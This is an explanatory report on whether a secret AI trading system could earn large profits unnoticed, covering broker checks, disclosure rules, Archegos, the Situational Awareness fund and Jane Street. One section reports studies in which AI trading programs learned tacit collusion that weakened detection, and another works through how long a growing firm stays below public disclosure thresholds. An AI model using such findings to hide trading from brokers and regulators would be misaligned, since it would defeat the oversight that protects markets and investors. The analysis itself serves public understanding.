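Failures across unrelated strategies would be stronger evidence. If a firm runs fifty strategies and each independently has a 5% chance of failing in a given month, ten or more should fail in the same month about once in 6,300 months. But one shock can hit many strategies together, as Jane Street's losses in July 2026 showed, so a firm would first look for a common cause in its own positions.

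Whether a losing trading partner can learn who is winning depends on where they trade. A currency dealer knows at least its client's company name, but a firm that loses money on an anonymous exchange doesn't know who it traded with and, unlike a regulator, cannot ask the broker. Mollick concedes this by describing the winning firm in his scenario as unknown.

Even a dealer who knows the client's identity sees the orders but not the reasoning that produced them. Better data, a faster connection, leaked news or a talented new employee could each produce the same markouts (price moves after a trade) as a superhuman model. The dealer might suspect AI if the client were a known AI developer, but could not confirm it from the trades alone.

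Mollick's prediction also assumes that the losers are traders who keep track of whom they lose to. A system that bought undervalued companies and held them for months would gain largely at the expense of pension funds and small investors who sold too early, and few of them would think a particular opponent had beaten them. If the system traded often and in professionals' markets, Mollick is probably right that they would feel the effects before the public heard of it, but they would be much less likely to know the cause.

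### AI traders that learned to hold back

Several AI systems trading at once might be harder to notice if they trade less aggressively than if they compete fiercely. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji put simple AI traders into a simulated market, which the discussant Yang (2025) describes as an infinitely repeated, generalised Kyle game. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than theory predicts for competing traders, although they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate.

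The Kyle example shows why holding back is profitable. In it, λ stays at five cents per 1,000 shares, and two traders know that a $100 share is worth $110.

| Orders | Expected price | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete and buy 66,667 shares | $106.67 | $222,222 |
| Both hold back and buy 50,000 shares | $105.00 | $250,000 |
| One buys 75,000 shares, the other 50,000 | $106.25 | $281,250 and $187,500 |

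Both programs are better off if both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more while the other is restrained. The programs learned two ways to overcome this temptation. One was a price-trigger strategy, which they learned where background trading was low in risk and many investors paid little attention to information. They traded cautiously until the price moved unusually far, as it would if somebody had bought too much, and then all traded aggressively, which made buying too much unprofitable.

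In other conditions, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Each used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the profit it expects from each action in each situation and adjusts the entry after every attempt. Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average, cautious trading earns 8, and the table has both figures right. One unlucky result of −20, given a weight of 10%, lowers the entry for aggressive trading to 7. The program then chooses cautious trading, and since it rarely tries aggressive trading again, it may never correct the error. In an interview for *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025), Dou explained that everyone can still profit because all the machines make the same mistake.

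Prices reflected less of what the programs knew, which is the important result for detection. A market maker watching the combined order flow would see less evidence of informed traders, even as those traders earned more. An investigator would find no messages between them. Goldstein told Rogelberg that regulators have traditionally looked for such communication. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the paper's abstract denies that there was one. If he is right, the behaviour also might not match any offence on a surveillance department's list.

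The programs in these experiments learned from trading profits and held back in response to prices and to one another, so the experiments do not show that AI systems learn to hide. The programs were also far simpler than a frontier AI model, and they traded in a simulation. A single secret system would have no equal to cooperate with. It would be like Kyle's lone informed trader, who already limits the size of each order because large orders move the price against the trader.

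Slides published by the European Central Bank (ECB) describe a second study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which programs that could plan ahead learned to cooperate differently, by buying together, inflating a bubble and then selling together. Prices became more volatile, so this kind of cooperation should be easier to notice than restraint.

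## What brokers and banks must know about a client

Unlike a firm on the other side of an anonymous trade, a trader's broker knows who made the profits. Brokers and banks must also by law ask about their clients and report suspicious ones, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone could quietly make a fortune by trading.

### Opening an account

Suppose the company owned by three employees of an AI developer applies for an account with an American broker. The broker must collect and verify the company's name, address and tax number. Under a 2016 rule of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that combats money laundering, it must also identify the company's *beneficial owners*, meaning every individual who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person who manages it. Each of the three employees owns a third, so the broker gets all three names. A trading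 subsidiary of a large AI developer may have no individual owner with a stake that large, in which case the broker gets only a manager's name under the rule.

The broker must also understand the purpose of the account well enough to know what transactions to expect. It would usually be enough for the client to say that it is investing its owners' savings in listed shares. A subsidiary would probably have to explain whose money it was trading, so its broker would then learn about the parent company.

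Brokers are required to know less about where the money came from. They must find out for certain private banking accounts of foreign clients, but for an ordinary American company they ask only if they think the risk justifies it. A $1 million deposit from three well-paid engineers might raise few questions.

A prime broker asks for much more information because it lends the client money and needs to judge whether the client can repay it. According to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of the bank's directors, every hedge fund client had to supply its performance, audited accounts once a year, and its net asset value (what the fund owns minus what it owes) every month. Each fund negotiated how much more it would disclose. A credit analyst then rated the fund on a scorecard that included its capital, spare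 cash, the volatility of its monthly returns and the risks of its strategy.

A superhuman trader with a Sharpe ratio of 5 would probably have done well on this scorecard, since growing capital and low volatility both helped a client's rating.

| What the broker asks | Basis in the United States |
|---|---|
| Name, address and tax number | Legal duty |
| Individuals who own at least 25% of a company, and one manager | Legal duty |
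| Purpose of the account | Legal duty |
| Source of the money | Legal duty for some foreign private clients; otherwise the broker's judgement of the risk |
| An individual's income, wealth and experience | Legal duty before the client may trade options |
| Strategy, leverage and track record | Commercial practice of lenders, which bank supervisors expect |
| Cash and positions at other brokers | Commercial practice, subject to negotiation |

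### The US rules in 2026

From 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act also required most small companies to report their owners directly to the government, but FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025. In August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what US persons had already reported, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

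Only certain foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their owners, and they need not name American ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. The Treasury presents the change as relief for small businesses. The broker's file and tax records are now among the few places where an official can look for the owner of a small American trading company.

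FinCEN has also relaxed the broker's own duty. Since 13 February 2026, a broker no longer has to identify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. The broker must still do so when the company opens its first account, when there is any sign that the earlier information was unreliable, and whenever the broker's own procedures call for a check (Orrick, *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements*, 2026).

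Hedge fund managers have never been subject to the full American money-laundering rules, according to American Banker's *Treasury pauses AML rule for investment advisors*. A rule adopted in 2024 would have made investment advisers run checks and report suspicious activity from 1 January 2026, but FinCEN has postponed it to 1 January 2028. FinCEN also intends to reconsider whom the rule should cover, according to its *Treasury Announces Postponement and Reopening of Investment Adviser Rule*. A manager usually knows the fund's investors but until then has no general duty to report suspicions about them. The fund's brokers have that duty, but the ownership rule does not make them identify the investors in a fund run by an SEC-registered adviser.

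In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks and brokers focus their money-laundering checks on higher-risk customers and activities. The public could comment until 9 June. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN proposes reforms to AML/CFT program requirements* notes that brokers would still have to keep checking on clients after they open an account. But a domestic company that trades shares in large listed companies with its owners' savings would probably count as low risk and might get less attention than now.

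### Suspicious activity reports

Once the account is open, the broker must watch for transactions that do not fit the client's profile. According to FinCEN, a bank must file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect money laundering, another crime or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. It must also file if a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. Brokers have the same $5,000 threshold and very similar tests.

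Only the test for unusual transactions could plausibly flag a lawful profit. Suppose the three employees' account grows from $1 million to $50 million in six months. A program that compares balances with client profiles might flag it, and someone at the broker would then look at the trades. If the company had bought shares just before five takeovers, the broker would have reason to suspect insider trading. If it had made thousands of small gains in heavily traded shares, the broker could reasonably conclude that the client trades well.

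The broker has a record of every trade, so it doesn't have to rely on the client's word for where this money came from. The employees' bank sees only a very large transfer into the account of someone on a salary. It may well ask where the money came from, and statements from the broker would show this.

The law forbids brokers, banks and officials from telling the client that a report exists. A client who knew could move the money or destroy evidence. Secrecy also protects innocent people, since a report contains only a suspicion, and makes staff less afraid to write one. The public knows, for example, that Balli's broker closed his account three months before his arrest, but not whether the broker had reported him. Reports occasionally leak. In 2020 journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 of them, and the Treasury employee who leaked them went to prison.

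FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 financial year, or about 13,000 a day. Securities and futures firms filed 102,000 of them, roughly 2%. FinCEN does not say how many of the reports officials read. It counted 63.9 million searches of its data, which also include reports of large cash payments. Agencies that have built the data into their own systems made 61.4 million of those searches, some of which may have been automatic checks that no person looked at.

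Investigators seem to use suspicious activity reports mostly to learn more about people they already suspect. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service searched FinCEN's data in 94% of their cases, but only about a tenth of the investigations they opened had begun with a suspicious activity report. About 20,000 reports, or 0.4% of the year's total, named people under investigation in five FBI programmes covering financial crime, terrorism, corruption and organised crime.

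The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed its members in 2018 and found that the authorities had followed up on about 4% of their suspicious activity reports. Officials can read a report without contacting the bank, so they probably read more than that. Even so, a report about an unusually successful trader could easily go unread until an investigator searched for the trader's name for another reason.

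Officials who reasonably suspect a person of terrorism or money laundering can also have FinCEN ask nearly 14,000 financial institutions whether the person is a client. In 2025 FinCEN sent 1,065 such requests, covering 6,883 subjects, and received 64,259 positive replies. Banks and brokers that register with FinCEN may also share information with one another about possible money laundering or terrorism. Neither power allows inquiries about a client merely because the client's trades keep making money.

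### Archegos

The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 is a good test of whether brokers would notice a sudden fortune. Archegos managed the personal wealth of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It had about $2 billion of its own capital in April 2020 and $8.1 billion at Credit Suisse's review in January 2021. Prosecutors later put the peak, in March 2021, at more than $35 billion. Very few people outside its banks knew how large it had become.

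Those banks had good reason to look closely at Hwang, whose previous firm had pleaded guilty to wire fraud and settled insider trading allegations with the SEC in 2012. Credit Suisse's anti-money-laundering staff still cleared him in 2014. In 2015 the prime brokerage business argued for keeping him as a client, partly because of his strong performance. Compliance staff decided in October 2018 to suspend the relationship but reversed the decision within a week, after the business objected. The reviews were about Hwang's past offences, and his profits counted in his favour.

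Most of Archegos's positions at Credit Suisse were total return swaps. The banks' purchases of the underlying shares pushed up the price, and Archegos could use the resulting profit as collateral for more swaps. Where Credit Suisse asked for 7.5% collateral, a profit of $100 million could support another $1.3 billion of positions.

The same profits made the bank less safe. Suppose Archegos posted $7.5 million in initial collateral for a swap on $100 million of shares, and the shares doubled. The bank would have a $200 million position to unwind if Archegos failed, but the initial collateral would still be $7.5 million, or 3.75% of the position. Archegos could withdraw the $100 million gain. Archegos told Credit Suisse that its other prime brokers adjusted the collateral as the portfolio changed.

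Each bank could see the positions and profits that Archegos had with it, but not the whole portfolio. Credit Suisse also knew the names of six other prime brokers, and Archegos had said it held similar positions with them. The rules did not require Archegos to publish its swaps, and as a family office it was exempt from many of the reports that hedge funds file with regulators. On 25 March 2021, when it could no longer pay, Archegos told its prime brokers on a joint call that it had $120 billion of positions and $9 billion to $10 billion of capital left.

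Credit Suisse could have made a rough estimate of the danger earlier. In December 2020 Archegos told the bank's credit analysts that its five largest holdings were worth 175% of its net asset value. With capital of $8.1 billion, that would have been about $14 billion in five stocks. The analysts could not have relied on this figure, because Paul, Weiss thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank about its positions.

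Credit Suisse could see that something was wrong without knowing the total. By August 2020, its estimate of what it might lose if Archegos defaulted, at 95% confidence, was almost $530 million, against a limit of $20 million. The estimated loss in a stock market crash had reached $828 million in July, against a limit of $250 million. Managers responded by testing the portfolio against a milder crash. In early 2021 they raised the two limits to $50 million and $500 million, although their own review had just lowered Archegos's credit rating.

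Junior staff at the bank did object. In September 2020 a credit analyst complained that a salesperson was running the unit responsible for controlling these risks. In February 2021 engineers told the head of that unit that applying the rules for Archegos's ordinary loans to its swaps would require $3 billion more collateral. He had an analyst draft a proposal for less than half that amount, and Archegos ignored it. Between 11 and 19 March the bank paid out $2.4 billion that Archegos had asked to withdraw.

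Credit Suisse had the right to demand more collateral from Archegos at three days' notice, but staff feared that doing so would drive the client away. The bank earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020 and lost $5.5 billion on it in 2021, more than 340 times as much. It ousted nine executives and punished 23 people in all, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* reports that British and American supervisors also sharply criticised its prime brokerage business. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion and Morgan Stanley about $1 billion, while Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses.

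The banks had therefore reached the first three of the five stages. They had recorded the profits, Credit Suisse had flagged the account, and everyone involved knew who controlled it. But the public learned of the fortune only when it was collapsing, after it had grown by more than $30 billion on paper in a year.

The banks had not correctly explained the profits either. Credit Suisse's files describe a long-term investor who researched companies carefully. In 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation after prosecutors argued that his own buying had driven up the prices. A single bank would have struggled to establish that from its own share of the trades. If a fund secretly ran on a superhuman AI system, its prime broker's file might accurately describe it as a quantitative trader of American shares.

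Archegos kept breaking Credit Suisse's limits because it borrowed heavily and held huge positions in a few shares. This made it easier to notice than a trader with little debt and thousands of small positions, who could have made the same profit without breaking any of those limits.

The rules that followed Archegos's collapse help regulators more than they help banks. Dealers must now report swaps on single shares, so officials can add up one client's swaps across the reporting dealers. The SEC had planned this requirement before the collapse, but it took effect eight months afterward. In December 2021 the SEC proposed that traders publicly disclose very large positions of this kind, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. A bill in Congress to bring larger family offices under SEC supervision never became law. In December 2024 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for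 bank supervision, published guidelines that call for banks to get fuller information from clients like Archegos. Banks still depend largely on what clients tell them about their positions elsewhere.

### What worries a broker about a winning client

Brokers watch for losses they might have to bear and crimes they might help commit. Large profits alone raise neither concern if the client posts enough collateral. Even at Archegos, the risk staff worried about the size of the positions, not about how Hwang had made so much money so quickly. Lenders to the Situational Awareness fund demanded more collateral in July 2026, when the fund was losing money.

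A bank can become suspicious of a client because of returns alone, and the best example is JPMorgan, Bernard Madoff's bank. In October 2008 it told the British authorities that Madoff's returns looked "too good to be true" because they were so consistently ahead of his competitors'. It did not file a report in the United States, and in January 2014 it agreed to forfeit $1.7 billion to settle criminal charges over its failures. But JPMorgan had put its own money into funds that invested with Madoff, so it was worried about a loss. It also suspected that the returns were fake, whereas a prime broker that holds a client's shares and settles its trades can see that the profits are real.

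A broker may also study a winning client to copy its trades, as some dealers appear to do. A bank that sells a client a swap is well placed to do this because it knows exactly which shares the client wants. Credit Suisse's credit analysts knew each fund's net asset value and some of its holdings at other banks. To prevent traders from using this information, the bank let the analysts give its prime brokerage business only a broad range for the net asset value and nothing about the holdings.

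American law also requires brokers to have procedures against the misuse of confidential information, and clients' contracts often add further duties. Brokers do not always follow these rules. In January 2024 Morgan Stanley agreed to pay more than $249 million to settle charges that its staff had told other investors about clients' plans to sell large blocks of shares. The information banks can share openly is much less specific. Several prime brokers send their clients notes on what hedge funds as a group are buying and selling, but one fund's success would be hard to find in such totals.

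A broker that copies a client's trades has its own reason to keep quiet about them, but neither that reason nor its duty of confidentiality lets it withhold information from the authorities. If the SEC asks, the broker must hand over the owners' names and the account statements, even if nobody at the firm thought the profits were odd.

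## What has to be disclosed to the public

Brokers are not allowed to tell the public about a client's profits, so outsiders depend on legally required filings. In the United States, these filings reveal some large positions but rarely profits. Investment managers with large holdings of US shares must list them every quarter, and anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company must normally disclose the stake. Generally, only companies whose shares or bonds are sold to the public have to publish their earnings.

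A listed AI developer would therefore have to include a large trading gain in its next accounts, while a private one that made the same gain trading only futures and currencies might never have to publish anything.

### Form 13F

Investment managers with at least $100 million in US shares must file Form 13F, a public quarterly list of those holdings. Congress created the requirement in 1975, hoping investors would trust the markets more if they could see what large institutions owned.

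According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), the term "manager" covers any company that buys and sells securities for its own account, and anyone who manages other people's money. An AI developer that traded its own cash would have to file, and so would the small company owned by three employees in the earlier example. The developer's name should appear even if a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name does the trading, because a parent company counts as controlling its subsidiary's account. An individual who trades only a personal account is not a manager and does not file.

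Rule 13f-1, in eCFR's *Reporting by institutional investment managers of information with respect to accounts*, requires a manager to file reports if its reportable securities are worth at least $100 million on the last trading day of any month in a calendar year. The first report is due within 45 days after that year ends, and three more are due within 45 days after the end of each of the next three quarters. The manager must file all four even if its holdings have since fallen below $100 million.

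For each security, the manager gives the issuer's name, the type of security, the number of shares and their market value at the end of the quarter. The SEC publishes a list of reportable securities, mostly shares and funds that trade on American exchanges, along with certain options and convertible bonds. A good deal is left out:

- short positions, and options that the manager has sold to others;
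- futures, most swaps, currencies, ordinary bonds and cash;
- shares that trade only on foreign exchanges;
- anything the manager bought and sold again before the quarter ended;
- purchase prices, borrowing and profit.

A trading firm that ends each day with no positions could earn billions and have no holdings to disclose. A fund that owns $200 million of one company's shares and has sold short $200 million of a competitor's would appear from its public disclosures to be betting $200 million on rising prices.

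Managers can also ask the SEC to keep a position confidential, initially for three months to a year, for example while they are still buying. They have to justify the request, and the public form must note that information has been left out.

The SEC could make Form 13F cover more managers without a new law. The statute, reproduced in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *Section 13(f) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934*, lets the agency lower the threshold to as little as $10 million. The only serious attempt to change the threshold was a 2020 SEC proposal to raise it to $3.5 billion. The proposal met strong opposition, and the SEC never adopted it. Neither Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) nor K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) mentions any plan to amend Form 13F.

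### A company that grows 20% a month

Suppose the three employees' company starts 2027 with $10 million, all in reportable shares, and grows 20% a month after costs and taxes. After a year it would have almost nine times as much money, a far higher return than any established hedge fund sustains.

| Date | Value of the account | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January 2027 | $10 million | First orders enter the CAT |
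| End of December 2027 | $89 million | Still below the Form 13F threshold |
| End of January 2028 | $107 million | Passes the $100 million test |
| End of December 2028 | $795 million | Date of the holdings in the first filing |
| 14 February 2029 | About $1.04 billion | First Form 13F due |

The company can therefore grow a hundredfold over more than two years before it has to publish its holdings. More than a year of that time comes after it passes the threshold, because the deadline depends on the end of the calendar year. If it had started with $12 million, it would have held $107 million at the end of December 2027, and its first filing would have been due a year earlier, on 14 February 2028, when the account would have held about $141 million.

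Even the first filing would not show that the company had made a profit. Readers would see $795 million of shares under an unfamiliar name, and the name of the person who signed the form. The next filing, due in May 2029, would list about $1.37 billion. Readers might suspect a large gain, but the owners could also have put in more money.

Officials would have had confidential records much sooner. The trader could pass Form 13H's daily threshold of $20 million in February 2027 by selling its whole $12 million portfolio and buying another on the same day. Even if it spread those trades over each month, it would reach the monthly threshold of $200 million in early 2028. Its tax return for 2027, due in April 2028 unless it got an extension, would report its realised profits. Form PF would not apply, and even a hedge fund with the same growth would not have to file it until April 2029.

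### Stakes above 5%

A trader who concentrates on one company can become publicly known much earlier. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must file a Schedule 13D or the shorter Schedule 13G, according to Hodgson Russ' *SEC Reporting Obligations under Section 13 of the Exchange Act*. Unlike Form 13F, this rule applies to individuals trading for themselves.

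The money needed to reach 5% depends on the company's size. A 5% stake in a company worth $200 million costs $10 million, which is all the three employees' company had at the start, while the same stake in a company worth $1 trillion costs $50 billion. A superhuman trader who spread $1 billion across the largest American companies would own far less than 5% of each.

An investor who wants to influence the company has to file Schedule 13D within five business days. The filing must state the source of the money, the purpose of the investment and the prices of all trades in the previous 60 days. Anyone can estimate the investor's profit on those trades by comparing their prices with the current share price, so the schedule comes closer than most filings to showing a trading gain. Passive investors can instead file Schedule 13G, which does not require purchase prices, and many institutions have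 until 45 days after the quarter ends to file it.

People who agree to buy, hold or vote shares together count as a group, and the law adds up their stakes. If three engineers each bought 2% of a company under such an agreement, they would have to disclose 6%. In October 2026 the SEC warned that investors who coordinate their dealings with a company's management through an organisation can also form a group, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026).

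The EU and the UK have no equivalent of Form 13F, but their rules on disclosing large stakes are stricter and also cover swaps that pay out in cash. American ownership rules generally do not count these swaps, which helped keep Archegos's positions out of American filings.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold for a stake | More than 5% | 5%, or less in some countries, such as 3% in Germany | 3% of a British company |
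| Usual deadline | Five business days; later for many passive institutions | Four trading days | Two trading days |
| Cash-settled swaps | Generally do not count | Count | Count |
| Short positions | Holders' names not public | Names public from 0.5% of the company | Anonymous totals under rules made in 2025 |

### Short positions

A trader who foresees bad news can profit by selling short, and in the United States the public would not learn who did so. Twice a month, FINRA publishes the total number of shares sold short in each company, but not the sellers' names.

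In 2023 the SEC adopted Rule 13f-2, under which managers with large short positions would report them to the agency every month on a new form, Form SHO, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement 3235-0804 (2023 Final Rule)*. AIMA, a trade association for hedge funds, says they would have 14 days after the end of the month to file. The SEC would keep the managers' names confidential and publish only combined figures for each stock.

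Industry groups challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court sent it back to the SEC because the agency had not properly assessed the combined economic effects of this rule and a related one on securities lending. According to Ropes & Gray, the SEC has postponed compliance until 2 January 2028 and wants to reduce the cost to managers. Corso (2026), in *SEC Tees Up Revised Short Sale, Securities Loan Rules*, reports that by 20 November 2026 the agency had told the White House of its planned revisions.

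In the European Union, investors must tell the national regulator when their net short position reaches 0.1% of a company's share capital. At 0.5%, the position and the holder's name become public, normally on the next trading day. For a company worth €10 billion, these thresholds are €10 million and €50 million. A fund that successfully bet against several European companies could become known within days, and journalists could follow each change in its larger positions.

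The United Kingdom kept this system when it left the EU, but in 2025 the government made regulations that replace the public names with one anonymous total for each company. Supporters of anonymity argue that publishing names lets other traders copy short sellers or force prices up against them. The British regulator will still receive the names of large short sellers.

### Company accounts

Private American companies generally do not have to publish accounts. Private British companies must file theirs at Companies House, a public register, within nine months of the end of their financial year, although small companies can leave out the profit and loss account. Newspapers report the profits of XTX Markets, a private London trading firm, from the accounts it files there.

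To sell shares to the public, a private firm has to disclose its finances, as Virtu did in March 2014. Virtu reported in its prospectus that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days from 2009 to 2013. It credited its risk management and technology for this record, which it presented as a reason to buy its shares.

Many readers saw Virtu's nearly perfect trading record as evidence of an unfair advantage. Three weeks later, the journalist Michael Lewis published *Flash Boys*, which claimed that high-speed traders had rigged the American stock market. Lewis cited Virtu's record and argued that such results required a huge information advantage. New York's attorney general was already investigating high-speed trading. Virtu postponed its share sale in April 2014 and listed a year later.

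Virtu's chief executive, Douglas Cifu, explained that the firm made money on only slightly more than half of its trades. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that every trade wins or loses $1 and that 51% of trades win. A day with *n* trades then brings an average gain of 0.02 × n dollars, with a standard deviation of about √n. For only one day in 1,238 to end in a loss, the average has to be about 3.15 standard deviations above zero, so

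0.02 × √n = 3.15, which gives n ≈ 25,000

A high-speed firm can easily make 25,000 trades a day. Real trades differ in size and their outcomes are not independent, so Virtu would have needed more trades or a larger edge than in this calculation. But the calculation shows that a firm can profit almost every day without nearly perfect forecasts. If Virtu's daily results followed a bell curve, its yearly Sharpe ratio was about 50, ten times that of the engineer in the earlier example. The public argument was about whether Virtu's speed was fair.

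Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so its trading income would now be much harder to keep private. Listed companies publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter. If Anthropic's financial year ends in December, its first annual report as a listed company should be due by the end of March 2027. The prospectus also had to include audited accounts for earlier years, where any large trading profit should have appeared.

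Under the SEC's accounting rules, a company whose main business is not trading must show gains on securities separately from its ordinary sales unless they are too small to matter to investors. Managers must also explain any unusual event that had a material effect on income. If trading became a separate business with at least a tenth of the company's revenue, profit or assets, the company would have to report that business's results separately.

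No fixed sum makes a gain material. Accountants often start from 5% of profit before tax, but the SEC's staff have warned them not to rely on a percentage alone. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) cites an average analyst forecast of $54.7 billion for Anthropic's 2026 revenue. A trading gain of $100 million would be about 0.2% of that and might appear in the same line as interest on the company's cash. But if Anthropic were close to breaking even, the same gain could turn a loss into a profit, which would matter to investors. A gain of $10 billion would be 18% of revenue, and Anthropic could not reasonably leave it unexplained.

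That explanation would not have to describe the trading method. Virtu publishes its results every quarter without publishing its programs, and Anthropic could likewise report "gains on quantitative trading". But Anthropic could not lawfully mislead investors about the source of the money, and analysts would ask why an AI developer had suddenly become a successful trader. If the trading involved at least $100 million of American shares, Form 13F would also show some of the positions.

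These duties depend on whether a company is listed. OpenAI remains private, and NDTV Profit (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a public listing in 2026 "ill-advised". Alphabet, which owns Google, is listed but so large that a $1 billion trading gain would have been less than 0.3% of its 2024 revenue.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting listed companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, in place of three quarterly ones. Orrick's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Semiannual Reporting by Reporting Companies* (2026) stresses that this would be optional and that the quarterly form would remain. According to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, the new report would be due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ends. A trading gain made in January could stay out of the accounts until mid-August instead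 of mid-May, and one made in July until the following year's annual report. Investors would also find it harder to spot a single exceptional quarter.

The proposal was not yet final in late November, and A&O Shearman expected the SEC to adopt several of its main reforms in early 2027. Another proposed reform would give newly listed companies at least five years of lighter requirements. They might not need an auditor's opinion on their internal financial controls during that time, but they would still have to publish audited accounts.

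### The Situational Awareness fund

The hedge fund Situational Awareness shows what the public can and cannot learn about a sudden fortune from Form 13F. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. He then published a 165-page essay, also called *Situational Awareness*, in which he predicted very rapid progress in AI and enormous demand for chips, electricity and data centres. Late that year he started the fund with about $225 million to invest on the basis of these predictions, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), an article on a German investment site. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe.

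The fund had to file Form 13F almost at once because of its size. It passed $100 million near the end of 2024, so its first filing came out in February 2025 and listed its holdings at the end of 2024. The financial press began to follow the filings, and investors could see which stocks a well-known AI insider was buying. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% in the first half of that year.

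The fund gained 193% after fees in 2025 and a reported 439% in the first half of 2026, enough to turn $1 invested at the start of 2025 into almost $16 by the end of June 2026. These percentages came from letters to investors and press reports. Nobody could have calculated them from the fund's Form 13F filings, which did not show how much it had borrowed and left out its stake in Anthropic, then still a private company.

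By July the fund held about four dollars of shares for every dollar of its own capital. If it had started the year with that much leverage and left the positions alone, a 110% rise in the shares would have produced a gain of about 440%, before interest. If the shares had fallen 17%, the fund would have lost about two-thirds of its capital.

In July the shares of AI hardware companies fell sharply, and the memory-chip maker Sandisk dropped to less than half its June high. This led to the fund's 67% loss for the month and the forced sale to Citadel. Citadel took the shares in a single block on 30 July, and *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* reports that many of them rose by 20% or more that day. Business Standard (2026) puts the fund's assets at $45 billion at their peak and about $10 billion afterwards, mostly in private investments.

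Form 13F gave no warning of this. At the end of June the fund held almost 2.5 million Sandisk shares worth $5.7 billion, but the filing that listed them was not due until 14 August, and by then Citadel owned most of the portfolio.

The next filing, on 16 November, listed nine positions worth $1.58 billion at the end of September. The largest was $441 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power. The fund owned more than a fifth of one class of SharonAI's shares, far above the 5% threshold for a separate ownership filing. About $1.04 billion of the total was in options to buy shares or fund units. Filers report options on Form 13F at the full value of the underlying securities, so the fund had probably paid much less for them.

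The list was again out of date when it appeared. SharonAI's shares had fallen 58% in October, and NDTV Profit points out that readers could not tell whether the fund still owned them. The fund's most valuable holding, a stake in Anthropic reportedly worth about $5 billion, was not on the list. If the fund still holds those shares at the end of December, they should appear in the filing due on 16 February 2027, since Anthropic is now publicly traded.

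The Wall Street Journal reported on 26 November that the fund's third-quarter letter gave a loss of 65% for the quarter and a gain of 88.5% for the year to September. IBTimes UK shows that the figures are consistent, because £100 that grows by 439% becomes £539, and a 65% loss then leaves about £189.

Observers attributed the gains to borrowed money and to the rise in AI-related shares, which Aschenbrenner had publicly predicted. The evidence fits both explanations well. His essay set out the strategy before the fund existed, the filings showed him buying the kinds of companies he had written about, and the July crash revealed how much he had borrowed. He gave a similar account in his November letter, blaming the size of the loss on how he had structured the fund, not on his view of AI.

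Observers could explain Aschenbrenner's investments unusually easily because he had published his reasons for them. A developer that let a secret AI system choose its investments might also buy chip makers and power companies, so its Form 13F could look much like his. Readers could then explain its gains without suspecting a secret system, and nothing in the form would lead them to look for another explanation.

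## How journalists, rivals and courts expose secret profits

Outsiders usually learn of a trading profit when someone tells them, because filings rarely show it. The best-documented recent case is Jane Street's options trading in India, which earned the firm about $1 billion in 2023. The public found out in April 2024 because Jane Street had gone to court to protect the secret.

### A billion dollars in India

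Jane Street gave its own history of the strategy in its *Amended Complaint* (2024) against Millennium and the two departed traders, Schadewald and Spottiswood. Its researchers started studying the market in 2018. Their findings were so counterintuitive that colleagues doubted them, and in 2023 the firm made deliberately expensive trades to check them. The strategy had already earned some money by then. Profits grew in the first half of 2023 and multiplied in the second, while the team grew from five people to about twenty-five.

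According to the complaint, Schadewald suggested leaving the strategy's profits out of the firm's internal profit-and-loss records because he worried that such large figures might attract attention and lead to a leak of the strategy. Outsiders had only totals for the whole firm, which took in more than $7 billion in the first nine months of 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Accuses Millennium, Ex-Traders of Stealing Strategy* (2024).

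The secret came out because those profits fell. Jane Street said they dropped 50% in March 2024, just after the traders left, and that a newcomer was placing orders that mirrored its own. Jane Street sued on 12 April. At the hearing a week later, Millennium's side named the blacked-out market as India, as Business Today (2024) reported. The $1 billion figure came out at the same hearing. Bloomberg's *Millennium Slams Jane Street ‘Gamesmanship’ in Secrets Case* (2024) describes the disclosure as inadvertent.

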